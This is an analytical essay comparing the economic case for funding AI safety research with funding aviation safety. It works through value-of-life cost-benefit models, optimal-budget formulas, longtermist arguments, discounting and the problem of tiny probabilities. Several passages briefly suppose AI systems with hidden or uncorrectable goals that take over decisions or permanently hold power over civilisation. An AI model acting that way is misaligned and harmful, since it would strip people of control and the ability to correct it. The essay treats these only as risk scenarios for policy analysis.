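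These accidents limit what a funder can conclude from aviation's record. The low death rate depends on inspectors, controllers and managers continuing to do their jobs, and research money pays for few of them. But some new dangers do call for research. IATA reports that jamming of satellite navigation signals rose by 67 per cent between 2023 and 2025, and that spoofing incidents, in which false signals give an aircraft the wrong position, rose by 193 per cent. Airliner designers in the 1990s had little reason to prepare for that. Research on navigation that resists false signals could prevent a type of crash that does not yet appear in the records, so its value would be harder to measure.

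## The case for AI safety research from the lives of people now alive

The method used to value a runway barrier also works for a danger that has never killed anyone, as long as somebody can estimate the danger's probability and how far a measure would lower it. If removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, removing it for all 330 million Americans is worth about $33 trillion, slightly more than the country produces in a year. Supporters of AI safety research can therefore argue for it without mentioning future generations. If advanced AI has even a small chance of killing most people now alive, those people have reason to pay a great deal to reduce that chance.

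### From a century's risk to one person's

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this argument to the US government. They deliberately leave out future generations because they think voters would reject the sacrifices that a policy based on those generations' interests could require.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider three causes. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Ord got the AI figure by multiplying a 50 per cent chance that somebody builds AI with general human-level abilities by 2120 by a 20 per cent chance that building it leads to existential catastrophe.

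If the three dangers are independent, the chance of escaping all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 per cent, which leaves a 17 per cent risk per century. Spread evenly over ten decades, that is 1.85 per cent per decade. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so a catastrophe that killed 5 billion would kill at least five people in nine. An American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe over the decade is then at least 5/9 × 1.85 per cent, or 1.03 per cent. Allowing for Americans who die of other causes first lowers this to about 1 per cent. Shulman and Thornley note that this is roughly ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident.

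Two steps in this calculation are weak. It treats every case in Ord's 10 per cent as mass death, but his figure is for existential catastrophe, which includes futures where AI systems permanently take control and most people survive. It also spreads the risk evenly over time, though Shulman and Thornley concede that the most dangerous years for AI may come after this decade. The calculation understates the risk from pandemics, since Ord's 3 per cent leaves out any that would kill billions without permanently ending civilisation. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three.

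### A package costing $400 billion

Shulman and Thornley then propose measures for the next ten years. Most of the money would go to reducing biological risks. Federal plans for vaccines, protective equipment and laboratory safety would cost about $176 billion, and a network to monitor wastewater for unfamiliar genetic material would cost about $122 billion. They allow up to $10 billion for reducing nuclear risk and up to $10 billion for AI safety research and governance. The total is about $320 billion, which they raise to $400 billion to be safe.

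They assume the package would lower the risk of global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. To make this plausible, they ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what people know about this one, and claim the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. They think this is a modest assumption, but it is a judgement that no trial or accident record supports.

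The rest is standard cost-benefit analysis. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley suppose that the government pays at once and the benefit arrives after ten years. Discounting at 7 per cent a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, which is still more than the cost. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share is worth $517 billion.

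Those assumptions are cautious. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is that the package would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which gives a benefit-cost ratio above 5. With a central value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the ratio is above 20.

AI accounts for only about 3 per cent of the package, however, and much of the rest could pay for itself by preventing smaller disasters. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Shulman and Thornley calculate that lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would justify spending $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost. The whole package could therefore have a good benefit-cost ratio because of wastewater monitoring and vaccines, even if the AI research achieved nothing.

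Their figures imply a break-even point for the AI research. If lowering the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then $10 billion of research pays for itself if it lowers that probability by about 1 in 65,000. At Ord's rate, the AI risk for one decade is a little over 1 per cent, so the research would have to remove about 1/700 of that risk. To match the return of $11 per dollar that the National Institute of Building Sciences estimates for building codes, it would have to remove about 1/60.

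### Jones's model of the best budget

Shulman and Thornley test whether a given package is worth its price, while Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks how large the budget should be. He begins with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP, mostly by staying at home, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of people. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones gives the comparison limited weight because nobody has shown that 4 per cent was the right amount to give up.

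In his model a person has an income y and divides it between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x. At the end of the period there is a single chance, δ(x), that everyone dies, and it falls as x rises. People who survive go on to enjoy the rest of their lives, which have a value V. A discount factor, β, makes that later value count slightly less. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

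u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) β V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction the person gets from consumption. At the best x, moving one more dollar in either direction would bring no gain, which economists call the first-order condition:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) β V

The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the fall in risk which that dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the life at stake. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing them by u′(c)c turns the condition into a statement about shares of income:

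s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

In this version, s is the share of income spent on safety and δ is the size of the risk. The elasticity, η, is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption is v. With a life valued at $10 million and average US consumption of $56,000 a year, v is about 180.

Jones first puts in numbers that he considers low. He supposes that 1 per cent more spending would reduce the risk by only a hundredth of 1 per cent of its size, and that the risk is 1 per cent:

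0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The best budget would therefore be about 1.8 per cent of GDP, but this is only a rough guide because the elasticity and the remaining risk both change as spending rises. To calculate the best budget properly, Jones has to assume a curve that relates spending to risk. In his baseline, the danger arrives in ten years and spending can remove at most half of a 1 per cent risk. Spending an entire year's GDP would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent.

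Under these assumptions, the best budget is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67 per cent. If the initial risk is 0.5 per cent, the best budget is 8.3 per cent. Giving weight to one future generation the size of the present one raises the best budget to 29.5 per cent.

In Jones's 10 million simulations, the initial risk ranged from zero to 2 per cent, the removable share of that risk from zero to 100 per cent, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best budget averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent. The abstract of the published chapter keeps the working paper's headline figures but refers to risks over the next "decade or two" instead of the next "decade". In slides from August 2025, Jones reaches a practical conclusion much more modest than his baseline, saying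 it is easy to justify spending a third of 1 per cent of GDP, or about $100 billion.

### What the first dollar returns

Jones's model also implies a return on the first dollar, although he uses the formula for another purpose. He shows that the best budget is zero whenever

ξ × T × WTP < 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and WTP is what people would pay to remove all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. This product is the benefit of the first dollar divided by its cost, so it can also serve as a benefit-cost ratio. That reading, and the returns calculated from it below, are not Jones's own.

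In the baseline, the first dollar returns 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3 dollars, or about 4 without Jones's simplifying approximation. If the risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the first dollar returns 0.3 dollars (0.4 without the approximation), and the best budget is zero. The table gives Jones's budgets beside the returns from his exact formula.

| Assumptions | Best budget, share of GDP a year | Return on the first dollar |
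|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 4.2 |
| Initial risk 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% | 2.1 |
| Initial risk 0.1% | 0 | 0.4 |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk instead of 50% | 5.9% | 1.7 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2% | 1.4 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 9.8 |

When spending works better, as in the last row, the first dollar returns more than twice as much as in the baseline, but the best budget is smaller because less money is needed. So a huge ideal budget does not prove that the return on the first dollar is exceptional. A return of 4 would be respectable, but it is well below the estimated return on building codes.

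Even that return appears to be about ten times too high. US GDP is about $30 trillion a year. In the baseline, spending all of it for one year lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. A full point is worth about $33 trillion to Americans, so the benefit is about $8 trillion. The first dollars spent return somewhat more than the average, but still only about 40 cents each on Jones's inputs.

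The gap seems to come from a mismatch in units. The formula compares the effect of ten years of spending with the loss of one year's consumption, although people would have to give up the money in all ten years. Counting the full cost divides the baseline return by ten, which reduces the best baseline budget to zero. Many more of the random runs would also end at zero. With a risk of 5 per cent, the lower of the median answers in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the first dollar would return about 2 dollars.

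This correction doesn't change the value of the lives. Jones's $100 billion a year comes to $1 trillion over a decade. Before any discounting, that would be worth spending if it lowered the risk by 0.03 percentage points. The two analyses differ widely on how much a given sum would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley suppose that $400 billion would cut the risk from the three dangers they consider by 0.1 percentage points. On Jones's baseline curve, the same sum spent on AI alone would cut the risk by less than 0.005 points, about a twentieth as much. Both numbers are assumptions, and the choice between them affects the result more than whether a life is valued at $7 million or $14 million.

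### Trading risk for growth

Jones takes it for granted that somebody will build advanced AI. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also ask how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for the wealth it might bring. They split the probability of disaster into four parts: p₁, that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives; p₂, that it takes over the important decisions; p₃, that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start; and p₄, that its goals are good at first but nobody can correct them when they later go wrong. The probability of disaster is then

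p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

A person with no idea about any of the four, who sets each at 50 per cent, arrives at 19 per cent.

In Growiec and Prettner's main case, AI raises economic growth from 1.75 per cent a year to 30 per cent. A planner acting for humanity should accept this only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28 per cent. This limit depends heavily on θ, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ of 1.5, in line with most studies of individuals. At 1.5, satisfaction has a ceiling, so no amount of wealth makes up for a sizeable chance of death. If θ is 1, there is no ceiling, and the same planner would accept a risk of about 45 per cent.

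They then take the arrival of AI as given and calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to remove the danger, using the value of 1 because it produces lower estimates. The planner would give up as much as 87.5 per cent of consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. If the chance of bad goals at the start and the chance of uncorrectable goals later were each 1 per cent, the planner would still give up at least 10 per cent. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

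The 87.5 per cent is less alarming than it looks, because it comes out of an economy growing at 30 per cent a year. After about seven years, the remaining eighth would equal everything people consume today. The figure is also a poor guide to a research budget, because it is what people would give up to remove the danger completely and with certainty, and Growiec and Prettner do not model how much safety a given sum would buy. It also includes the welfare of people not yet born, since the planner in their model adds up welfare over an endless future. Even at a discount rate of 3 per cent, more than a fifth of the weight falls on years at least 50 years away.

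### Lashkari's objections

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, discussed Jones's paper at the conference where Jones presented it. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, he praises the paper as bold but doubts several of its foundations.

Lashkari asks what the money would be spent on. In the pandemic, closing a restaurant had a known cost and plainly reduced contact between people. It is much less clear what a government would buy with several per cent of GDP for AI safety. Climate change has more predictable trends and more concrete disasters, yet Lashkari puts US spending on preventing it at about 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of GDP. This objection is strong against Jones's baseline but much weaker against a first few billion dollars, because researchers can already describe projects of that size, such as tests for dangerous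 abilities and methods for finding hidden goals. A budget can also start small and grow if the early projects succeed. Lashkari also urges economists not to abandon important problems just because data are lacking.

He also questions the use of a single probability. Some people are averse to ambiguity: they dislike gambles whose odds they do not know. Lashkari shows how to include this aversion in the model. The planner considers a range of possible odds, judges each budget by its worst result within that range, and picks the budget whose worst result is least bad.

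This rule favours more spending on AI safety research when the planner is unsure only about the size of the risk, but forbids any spending when the research might also do nothing. A planner who knows how well safety spending works but thinks the risk could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent will spend as if it were 10 per cent, the worst case. If the planner also thinks the spending might do nothing, the worst case for any budget is that the risk is high and the money is wasted, so the planner spends nothing.

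The best answer is that the rule is too strict for research decisions. A planner who followed it would never pay for an experiment that might fail, including most experiments that made aircraft safer. Some early research is also worth funding because it shows whether the remedy works, which narrows the range of odds for later decisions.

Lashkari also questions whether safety spending can be separated from the development of AI, since most of the proposals he looked at for reducing the danger would affect how companies build AI systems. He puts all US investment in AI at about 1 per cent of GDP, so in Jones's baseline the country would spend around 16 times as much on making AI safe as on AI itself. The economist Joshua Gans goes further in *i think we will be ok*, arguing that the only known way to reduce the danger from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically, and that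 nobody will do this because AI is too valuable.

If Gans is right, safety costs far more in lost growth than in research spending. Research could also add to the danger if it made systems easier to sell without making them much safer. Supporters can reply that a funder can pay for a particular test or method without paying for a more capable system, just as the FAA can pay for crash research without building aircraft. The results might also let developers reduce the danger at a lower cost than stopping development would. But a test that finds a hidden goal saves nobody if the developer releases the system anyway, so the value of the research depends partly on decisions the funder does not control.

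### Cheaper lives elsewhere

Other projects may save lives for much less than $7 million or $10 million each. Gans reports a related challenge from the economist Judith Chevalier, who calculated that society's spending on protection from asteroids implies a value of about $750,000 per life. At that value, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $7,500 per person instead of $100,000, and every return in Jones's model falls by a factor of 13.

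However, a government's spending on asteroids is weak evidence of what its citizens would pay, because legislators may neglect rare disasters. Shulman and Thornley want to correct that mistake. Treating low spending as proof that the lives are worth little assumes that the government already spends the right amount.

Shulman and Thornley reply to the broader objection by replacing the value of a life with the much lower thresholds that health analysts use for medical treatment. At $100,000 per year of healthy life, their package is worth $412 billion, barely more than its cost. At $50,000, an older threshold that analysts never raised for inflation, it would be worth about half as much. At that threshold, the package would be worth less than its cost if it lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points, but more than its cost if it lowered the risk by 0.5.

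By the same figures, a cut of 0.1 points would save about 8 million years of American life, at roughly $49,000 each before discounting. Fire extinguishers in aircraft lavatories were cheaper, at about $35,000 per year of life in today's money, but airlines installed them decades ago.

There are still cheap ways to save lives in poor countries. GiveWell has estimated that the best malaria programmes save a life for around $5,000. A funder who can spend there should also count everyone a global catastrophe would kill, not only Americans. On that count, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives, and Shulman and Thornley's package costs $80,000 per life saved. With their preferred estimate of 0.5 points, it costs $16,000 per life, still about three times GiveWell's figure for malaria.

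The AI research on its own might do better or worse than the package. Spending $10 billion on it would save lives as cheaply as the malaria programmes if it removed about 4 per cent of the AI risk that Ord's estimate implies for the decade. If it removed 1 per cent, each life saved would cost about $19,000. A funder choosing among all good causes should then prefer the malaria programmes, but the research would still return almost $7 per dollar on the cautious terms that Shulman and Thornley set for the US government.

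## The case from future generations, and the objection from tiny probabilities

A funder who counts only people now alive might still prefer malaria programmes to AI safety research. Counting future people as well changes the comparison, because human extinction would kill about 8 billion people and prevent the lives of everyone who might have come after them. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and in its strong form the overriding one.

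The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people think the reverse. His reason was that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and only the second war would end human history. Bostrom (2013) calculated in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that if a billion people could live on Earth at a time for a billion years, there could be 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) future lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. Toby Ord made a similar case in *The Precipice* (2020), where he put the total risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six.

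### What a million dollars might buy

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction in the next hundred years. They also assume that $1 billion of carefully aimed spending would prevent it in 1 per cent of the cases where it would otherwise happen. These figures imply that $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000. If the effect is proportional to the money, $1 million lowers it by 1 in 100 million.

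For the size of the future, their most cautious estimate is 10 billion lives per century for 10,000 centuries, roughly the lifespan of a typical mammal species. That makes 100 trillion lives, so for $1 million:

100 trillion × (1 ÷ 100 million) = 1 million lives

At $1 per life saved, $1 million saves a million lives. Greaves and MacAskill compare this with bednets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, or 250 lives for $1 million. Aviation research would fare badly in such a comparison, because even a discovery that ended all deaths aboard commercial aircraft for the next thousand years would save only about 200,000 lives at the recent rate of about 200 deaths a year.

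Greaves and MacAskill's preferred estimate of the number of future lives is 10 billion times larger than their cautious one, because it allows for people settling other planets and for conscious computer programs. The cautious estimate is a better test of the argument. On that estimate, the argument fails for asteroid detection, where astronomers have measured much of the risk, because a further $100 saves about 1/800 as many lives as $100 spent on bednets. It succeeds for AI, but there Greaves and MacAskill admit they have no hard evidence about cost-effectiveness.

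They also try figures they consider unreasonably pessimistic, with an AI risk of 0.001 per cent and $1 billion removing 0.001 per cent of it. Saving a life then costs $100,000. Bednets would save 25 times as many lives per dollar, but $100,000 is still far below the $14.2 million that the US government uses as the value of preventing a death. A funder choosing only between AI safety and aviation could therefore accept very low estimates and still favour AI safety, as long as they count future lives fully.

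That condition rules out discounting future lives simply because they come later. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a life a thousand years from now would count for about 1/21,000 of a life today, and the argument would fail. Most moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting. Economists are more divided. In a survey that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38 per cent of specialists supported a rate of zero.

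The argument is also more about where the next dollars should go than about the ideal budget. Greaves and MacAskill are unsure whether it would hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, likewise think the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism.

### If the danger never passes

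The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count fully and that expected value is the right guide. In *High risk, low reward* he objects to the arithmetic, starting from a simple model that Ord devised. Suppose each century of human life has the same value, v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

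A high risk of extinction makes the future less valuable, because people who survive this century face the same danger in the next and will probably not survive for long. If the risk is 20 per cent a century, the whole future is worth only four centuries of human life, compared with 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

In this model, lowering this century's risk by an amount a is worth a × v ÷ r. Each percentage point of prevention is therefore worth less when the risk is high and continues for ever, although people who think extinction is likely often see its likelihood as a reason to spend heavily on preventing it. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth only one extra century.

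The table applies this formula to Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI spending, with 10 billion lives per century. Thorstad does not apply it to these figures himself.

| Extinction risk in each century | Lives saved by $1 million | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 | $2,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | $100 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | $10 |
| None after this century, for 10,000 centuries | 1 million | $1 |

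The return in the first row is 2,000 times smaller than in the last. There, counting future people makes the research just six times or so as valuable as counting only the 8 billion people now alive. But at $2,000 per life, the research is still cheaper than bednets and far cheaper than aviation measures. Thorstad's objection badly weakens the claim that reducing extinction risk matters more than everything else, but it does much less damage to the claim that AI safety research is a better use of money than aviation research, if $1 billion would in fact lower the risk by 1 in 100,000.

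Thorstad tests whether more generous assumptions would restore the enormous values. If the value of a century grows with the square of the time elapsed, the tenth century is worth 100 times as much as this one. Cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent is then worth 4.5 times the value of this century. If value stays constant but the cut applies to every future century, it is worth about half the value of this century.

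### The time of perils

One assumption does restore them, which is that the risk will drop to a low level and stay there if humanity survives a "time of perils". The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through such a period, when they have the technology to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control it.

Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first should spend a great deal on surviving, because a long life may follow. The second will almost certainly die within the year anyway, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

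In his figures, the value of reducing risk depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts and how much risk remains afterwards. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and 0.01 per cent a century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 160 centuries of human life. If the later risk is 1 per cent a century, the same cut is worth 1.6 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the cut is worth a tenth of a century, however safe the world becomes afterwards.

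Ord expects humanity to become wiser, more patient and more united. Thorstad replies that political unity would not lower the risk nearly enough. China and India each contain more than 15 per cent of the world's people, so a world government would have fewer than seven times as many people to protect as either country does.

The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad doubts that this applies to AI or engineered viruses, because their danger comes more from new technology than from consumption. Nations also tend to rely on one another to pay for global safety.

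Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total risk from natural causes over the next century at only 1 in 10,000. Thorstad doubts that colonists on Mars would stop an AI system able to take over the Earth.

Thorstad sets aside the argument most relevant to AI safety research, that AI itself could end the dangerous period. An extremely capable and safe AI system might detect engineered viruses early and stop wars from escalating. Greaves and MacAskill also describe how an AI system in control of civilisation could copy itself and hold power for as long as civilisation lasted. If so, the danger from AI would come mainly during one transition, and a good result might last as long as a bad one. This is the best reply to Thorstad, but it assumes that AI will be powerful enough to suppress every other danger and that nobody will later misuse that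 power.

Longtermists can also reply that they don't need to be confident that the risk will fall. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that it stays at 20 per cent a century, and a 1 per cent chance that it falls almost to nothing after this century. The table's first and last rows then imply that $1 million saves about 10,500 lives on average, almost all of them from the unlikely case. That is roughly 20 times as many as if the high risk were certain to continue.

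### Risk over a century and risk over a billion years

A related paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023), argues that Bostrom's tiny reduction is larger than it looks. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk of extinction has to stay below about 2 in a million per century, which is around 100,000 times lower than a risk of 20 per cent. People alive now can affect the risk in this century and perhaps the next few, but they have little control over the risk in the year 500,000.

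Bostrom's calculation works only if surviving this century makes the rest of the billion years safe, so it also depends on the time of perils hypothesis.

Thorstad shows how much the error can matter by recalculating a well-known estimate for biological risk. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1 per cent in relative terms. Under one of their models, the programme would cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad assumes a total extinction risk of 20 per cent a century and counts only the reduction in this century's risk, which raises the cost to between $35,000 and $100,000.

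He compares these results with the best global health programmes, which cost about $100 per year of life saved, and biosecurity is far less cost-effective. It would compare quite well with aviation safety, where even lavatory fire extinguishers cost about $35,000 per year of life in today's money.

The number of future people may also be much smaller than longtermists suppose. Thorstad cites Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, who project that if fertility settles at about 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. If $1 million of AI research reduced the risk by 1 in 100 million, it would then save 200 to 300 future lives, about as many as the same money spent on bednets. Fertility could recover, and projecting it over centuries is unreliable, as Thorstad acknowledges, but the figure of 100 trillion future people assumes that it will recover.

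### Lives that never begin

Some people reject the premise that extinction is worse because it prevents future lives. In their view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. A person who is never born cannot miss anything, so the absence of future generations harms nobody. Many people find this natural when they think about families, since a couple who decide against having children do no wrong to the children they might have had.

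The same reasoning seems to imply that creating a miserable life is no worse than creating nobody, which few people accept. Some philosophers therefore argue that people have a duty not to create bad lives but no duty to create good ones. This asymmetry is hard to build into a complete theory of how to act under uncertainty.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that a huge population might still exist after an AI catastrophe, controlled for a very long time by AI systems or a dictator using them, and that safety research could improve those lives. This reply applies to many people who see no loss in extinction itself, but not to those who refuse to compare futures that contain different people. People in this second group can still count the billions who would die, as Shulman and Thornley do.

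### A bargain with the devil

Other critics accept the value of future lives but doubt that anyone should act on tiny probabilities. In the story known as Pascal's mugging, an unarmed man asks for a stranger's wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. The stranger thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the man is telling the truth. If value has no upper limit, the man can promise a reward so large that handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it. Fanaticism is the willingness to give up any sure good for a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one.

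Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard it is to avoid this without accepting something equally strange. Suppose a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives her a 99.9 per cent chance of 10 years, then a 99.8 per cent chance of 100 years, and so on. Each exchange looks worth making, because it multiplies the years by 10 and lowers the probability by only a thousandth of its value. But after 50,000 exchanges, her chance of getting anything is less than 1 in 10²¹, and she dies that night.

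Beckstead and Thomas name the three ways to respond. Under a reckless theory, she is right to make all the exchanges. Under a timid theory, she should at some point refuse a slightly smaller chance of a reward, no matter how much larger the reward becomes. Under a non-transitive theory, every exchange is an improvement, but the last ticket is not better than the first.

Under recklessness, any chance of an infinite reward, however small, would outweigh every finite good, so a reckless funder might abandon both aviation and AI safety for a project that promised eternal life. Timidity usually requires a limit on how much value there can be, or extreme caution about risk. It can also make today's best choice depend on events that nobody can affect. A funder with non-transitive preferences could prefer aviation safety to malaria work, malaria work to AI safety, and AI safety to aviation safety,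 and so could not rank the three.

Hayden Wilkinson defended fanaticism in 2022, mainly by arguing that the alternatives are worse. One alternative is that each additional good life adds less value when many good lives have already existed. A funder who accepted this would need to know how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt before deciding how much to risk for the future. Wilkinson finds it more plausible that ancient Egypt is irrelevant. His position still leaves the funder open to the mugger and does not clearly favour AI safety, because somebody can always propose a less likely project with a larger reward.

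Bradley Monton proposed in 2019 that people should treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. This gives people a reason to refuse the mugger, but any threshold is arbitrary, and people can divide a large risk into pieces that each fall below it. Suppose the threshold is one in a million. A regulator who considered each commercial flight separately would ignore its 1 in 5.6 million chance of a fatal accident, although there were 8 fatal accidents in 2025. The sensible answer is to consider all the flights together, but Monton's proposal doesn't specify which risks to group.

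In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds to the trilemma by giving up the search for a theory that covers such cases. He regards formal decision theory as a tool that breaks when the values are huge, and thinks people can reasonably put it aside. A funder who agrees could still use expected value for ordinary risks, but would have to decide whether a case involving 100 trillion future lives counts as ordinary.

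### Two probabilities

Critics who compare AI safety research to Pascal's mugging often confuse the probability of a catastrophe with the probability that one grant prevents it. According to Greaves and MacAskill, experts tend to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1 to 10 per cent. If those estimates are roughly right, the danger is at least as likely as many that people insure against. But in Greaves and MacAskill's cautious example, a $1 million grant has a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing the catastrophe.

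The second number alone is a poor reason to refuse the grant. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an American voter had, on average, a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If we ignored all chances below one in a million, we would have to reject voting as well. We might also have to reject a single aviation study, since the chance that it prevents a crash may be very small.

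Voters and aviation researchers can reply that their small contributions add up. The votes together are certain to decide the election, and hundreds of aviation studies together produce measures with visible effects, such as the runway beds that have stopped 26 aircraft. Even a study that achieves nothing is therefore part of a programme that regularly saves lives.

The effects of AI safety grants also add up, but the total effect remains uncertain. By Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, $1 billion of grants has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If the risk is 10 per cent and the money removes 1 per cent of it, the chance is 1 in 1,000. Neither chance is absurdly small, since US agencies already put a price on cuts in individual risk as small as 1 in 100,000. But the whole AI programme would still very probably make no difference, and if it did prevent a catastrophe,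 people might never know.

The truly tiny probabilities are in the estimates of how many people will live in the future. Greaves and MacAskill's middle estimate of a billion billion future lives could come entirely from a one-in-a-billion chance that people fill the solar system. A funder who ignored chances that small would have to drop that estimate, but could still count the 100 trillion lives on Earth if the time of perils is plausible enough. Rejecting fanaticism therefore rules out the most extravagant versions of the longtermist argument, but not AI safety research.

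AI safety work still differs from ordinary safety work in how likely it is to save anyone. If a new aviation or road safety measure lowered the risk of death for 330 million Americans by 1 in 100,000 each, and their risks were independent, it would almost certainly prevent about 3,300 deaths. An AI safety programme that lowered everyone's risk by the same amount would have one chance in 100,000 of preventing a catastrophe that would kill them all, and would otherwise save nobody. The expected number of American lives saved is the same. Greaves and MacAskill argue that a funder who especially wants to avoid terrible outcomes should favour preventing the catastrophe. The aviation or road measure is the better choice for a funder who especially wants to be sure of saving somebody.

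## The case for dividing the budget

A funder who wants both to prevent the worst outcomes and to be sure of saving some lives can pay for both kinds of research. Supporters of dividing the money cite diminishing returns, doubt about which moral assumptions are right, and a dislike of risk. Each reason leads to a different division, and some justify dividing the money only if the two fields are closely matched. Laws and shortages of skilled people also limit how a funder can divide the budget.

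### When returns fall

Suppose field A spends $1,000 million a year and field B spends $500 million. These numbers are invented. Returns in both are logarithmic, and a doubling of A's budget is worth 2.5 times as much as a doubling of B's. The value of the next dollar is then proportional to:

A: 2.5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0025

B: 1 ÷ 500 = 0.0020

A donor with $1 million should give it all to A, because a gift of that size barely changes either figure. A funder with $600 million changes both. The first $250 million goes to A, which brings A's budget to $1,250 million and its return down to B's level (2.5 ÷ 1,250 = 0.0020). From then on, the funder keeps the two returns equal by giving A $2.50 for every $1 given to B, so A gets $250 million of the remaining $350 million and B gets $100 million. This brings A's total to $500 million.

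The division does not need to be exact to produce most of the benefit. On the same scale, the best division produces 2.5 ln(1.5) + ln(1.2), or about 1.20 units of good. Giving everything to A produces 1.18, less than 2 per cent below the best, while dividing the money equally produces 1.13 and giving everything to B produces 0.79. Funding only one field therefore loses little if the funder chooses the better one, but about a third of the benefit if the funder chooses the other.

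Dividing the money also makes sense only if a doubling of the budget has similar value in each field. The whole $600 million should go to A if a doubling there is worth more than 3.2 times a doubling in B, and to B if it is worth less than about 0.9 times as much. Few people who have compared AI safety with aviation think the two are that close. For someone who thinks the next dollar does 1,000 times as much good in AI safety, that field's budget would have to grow a thousandfold before aviation became the better choice.

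Returns can fall faster than the logarithm implies if a field runs short of people. Coefficient Giving, a large funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that staff time is the main limit on its own grants. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grant-maker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. That money can still be spent later, so the funder has to compare aviation research this year with AI safety research next year, and should switch to aviation only if the delay destroys most of the value of the AI work.

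### Worldview diversification

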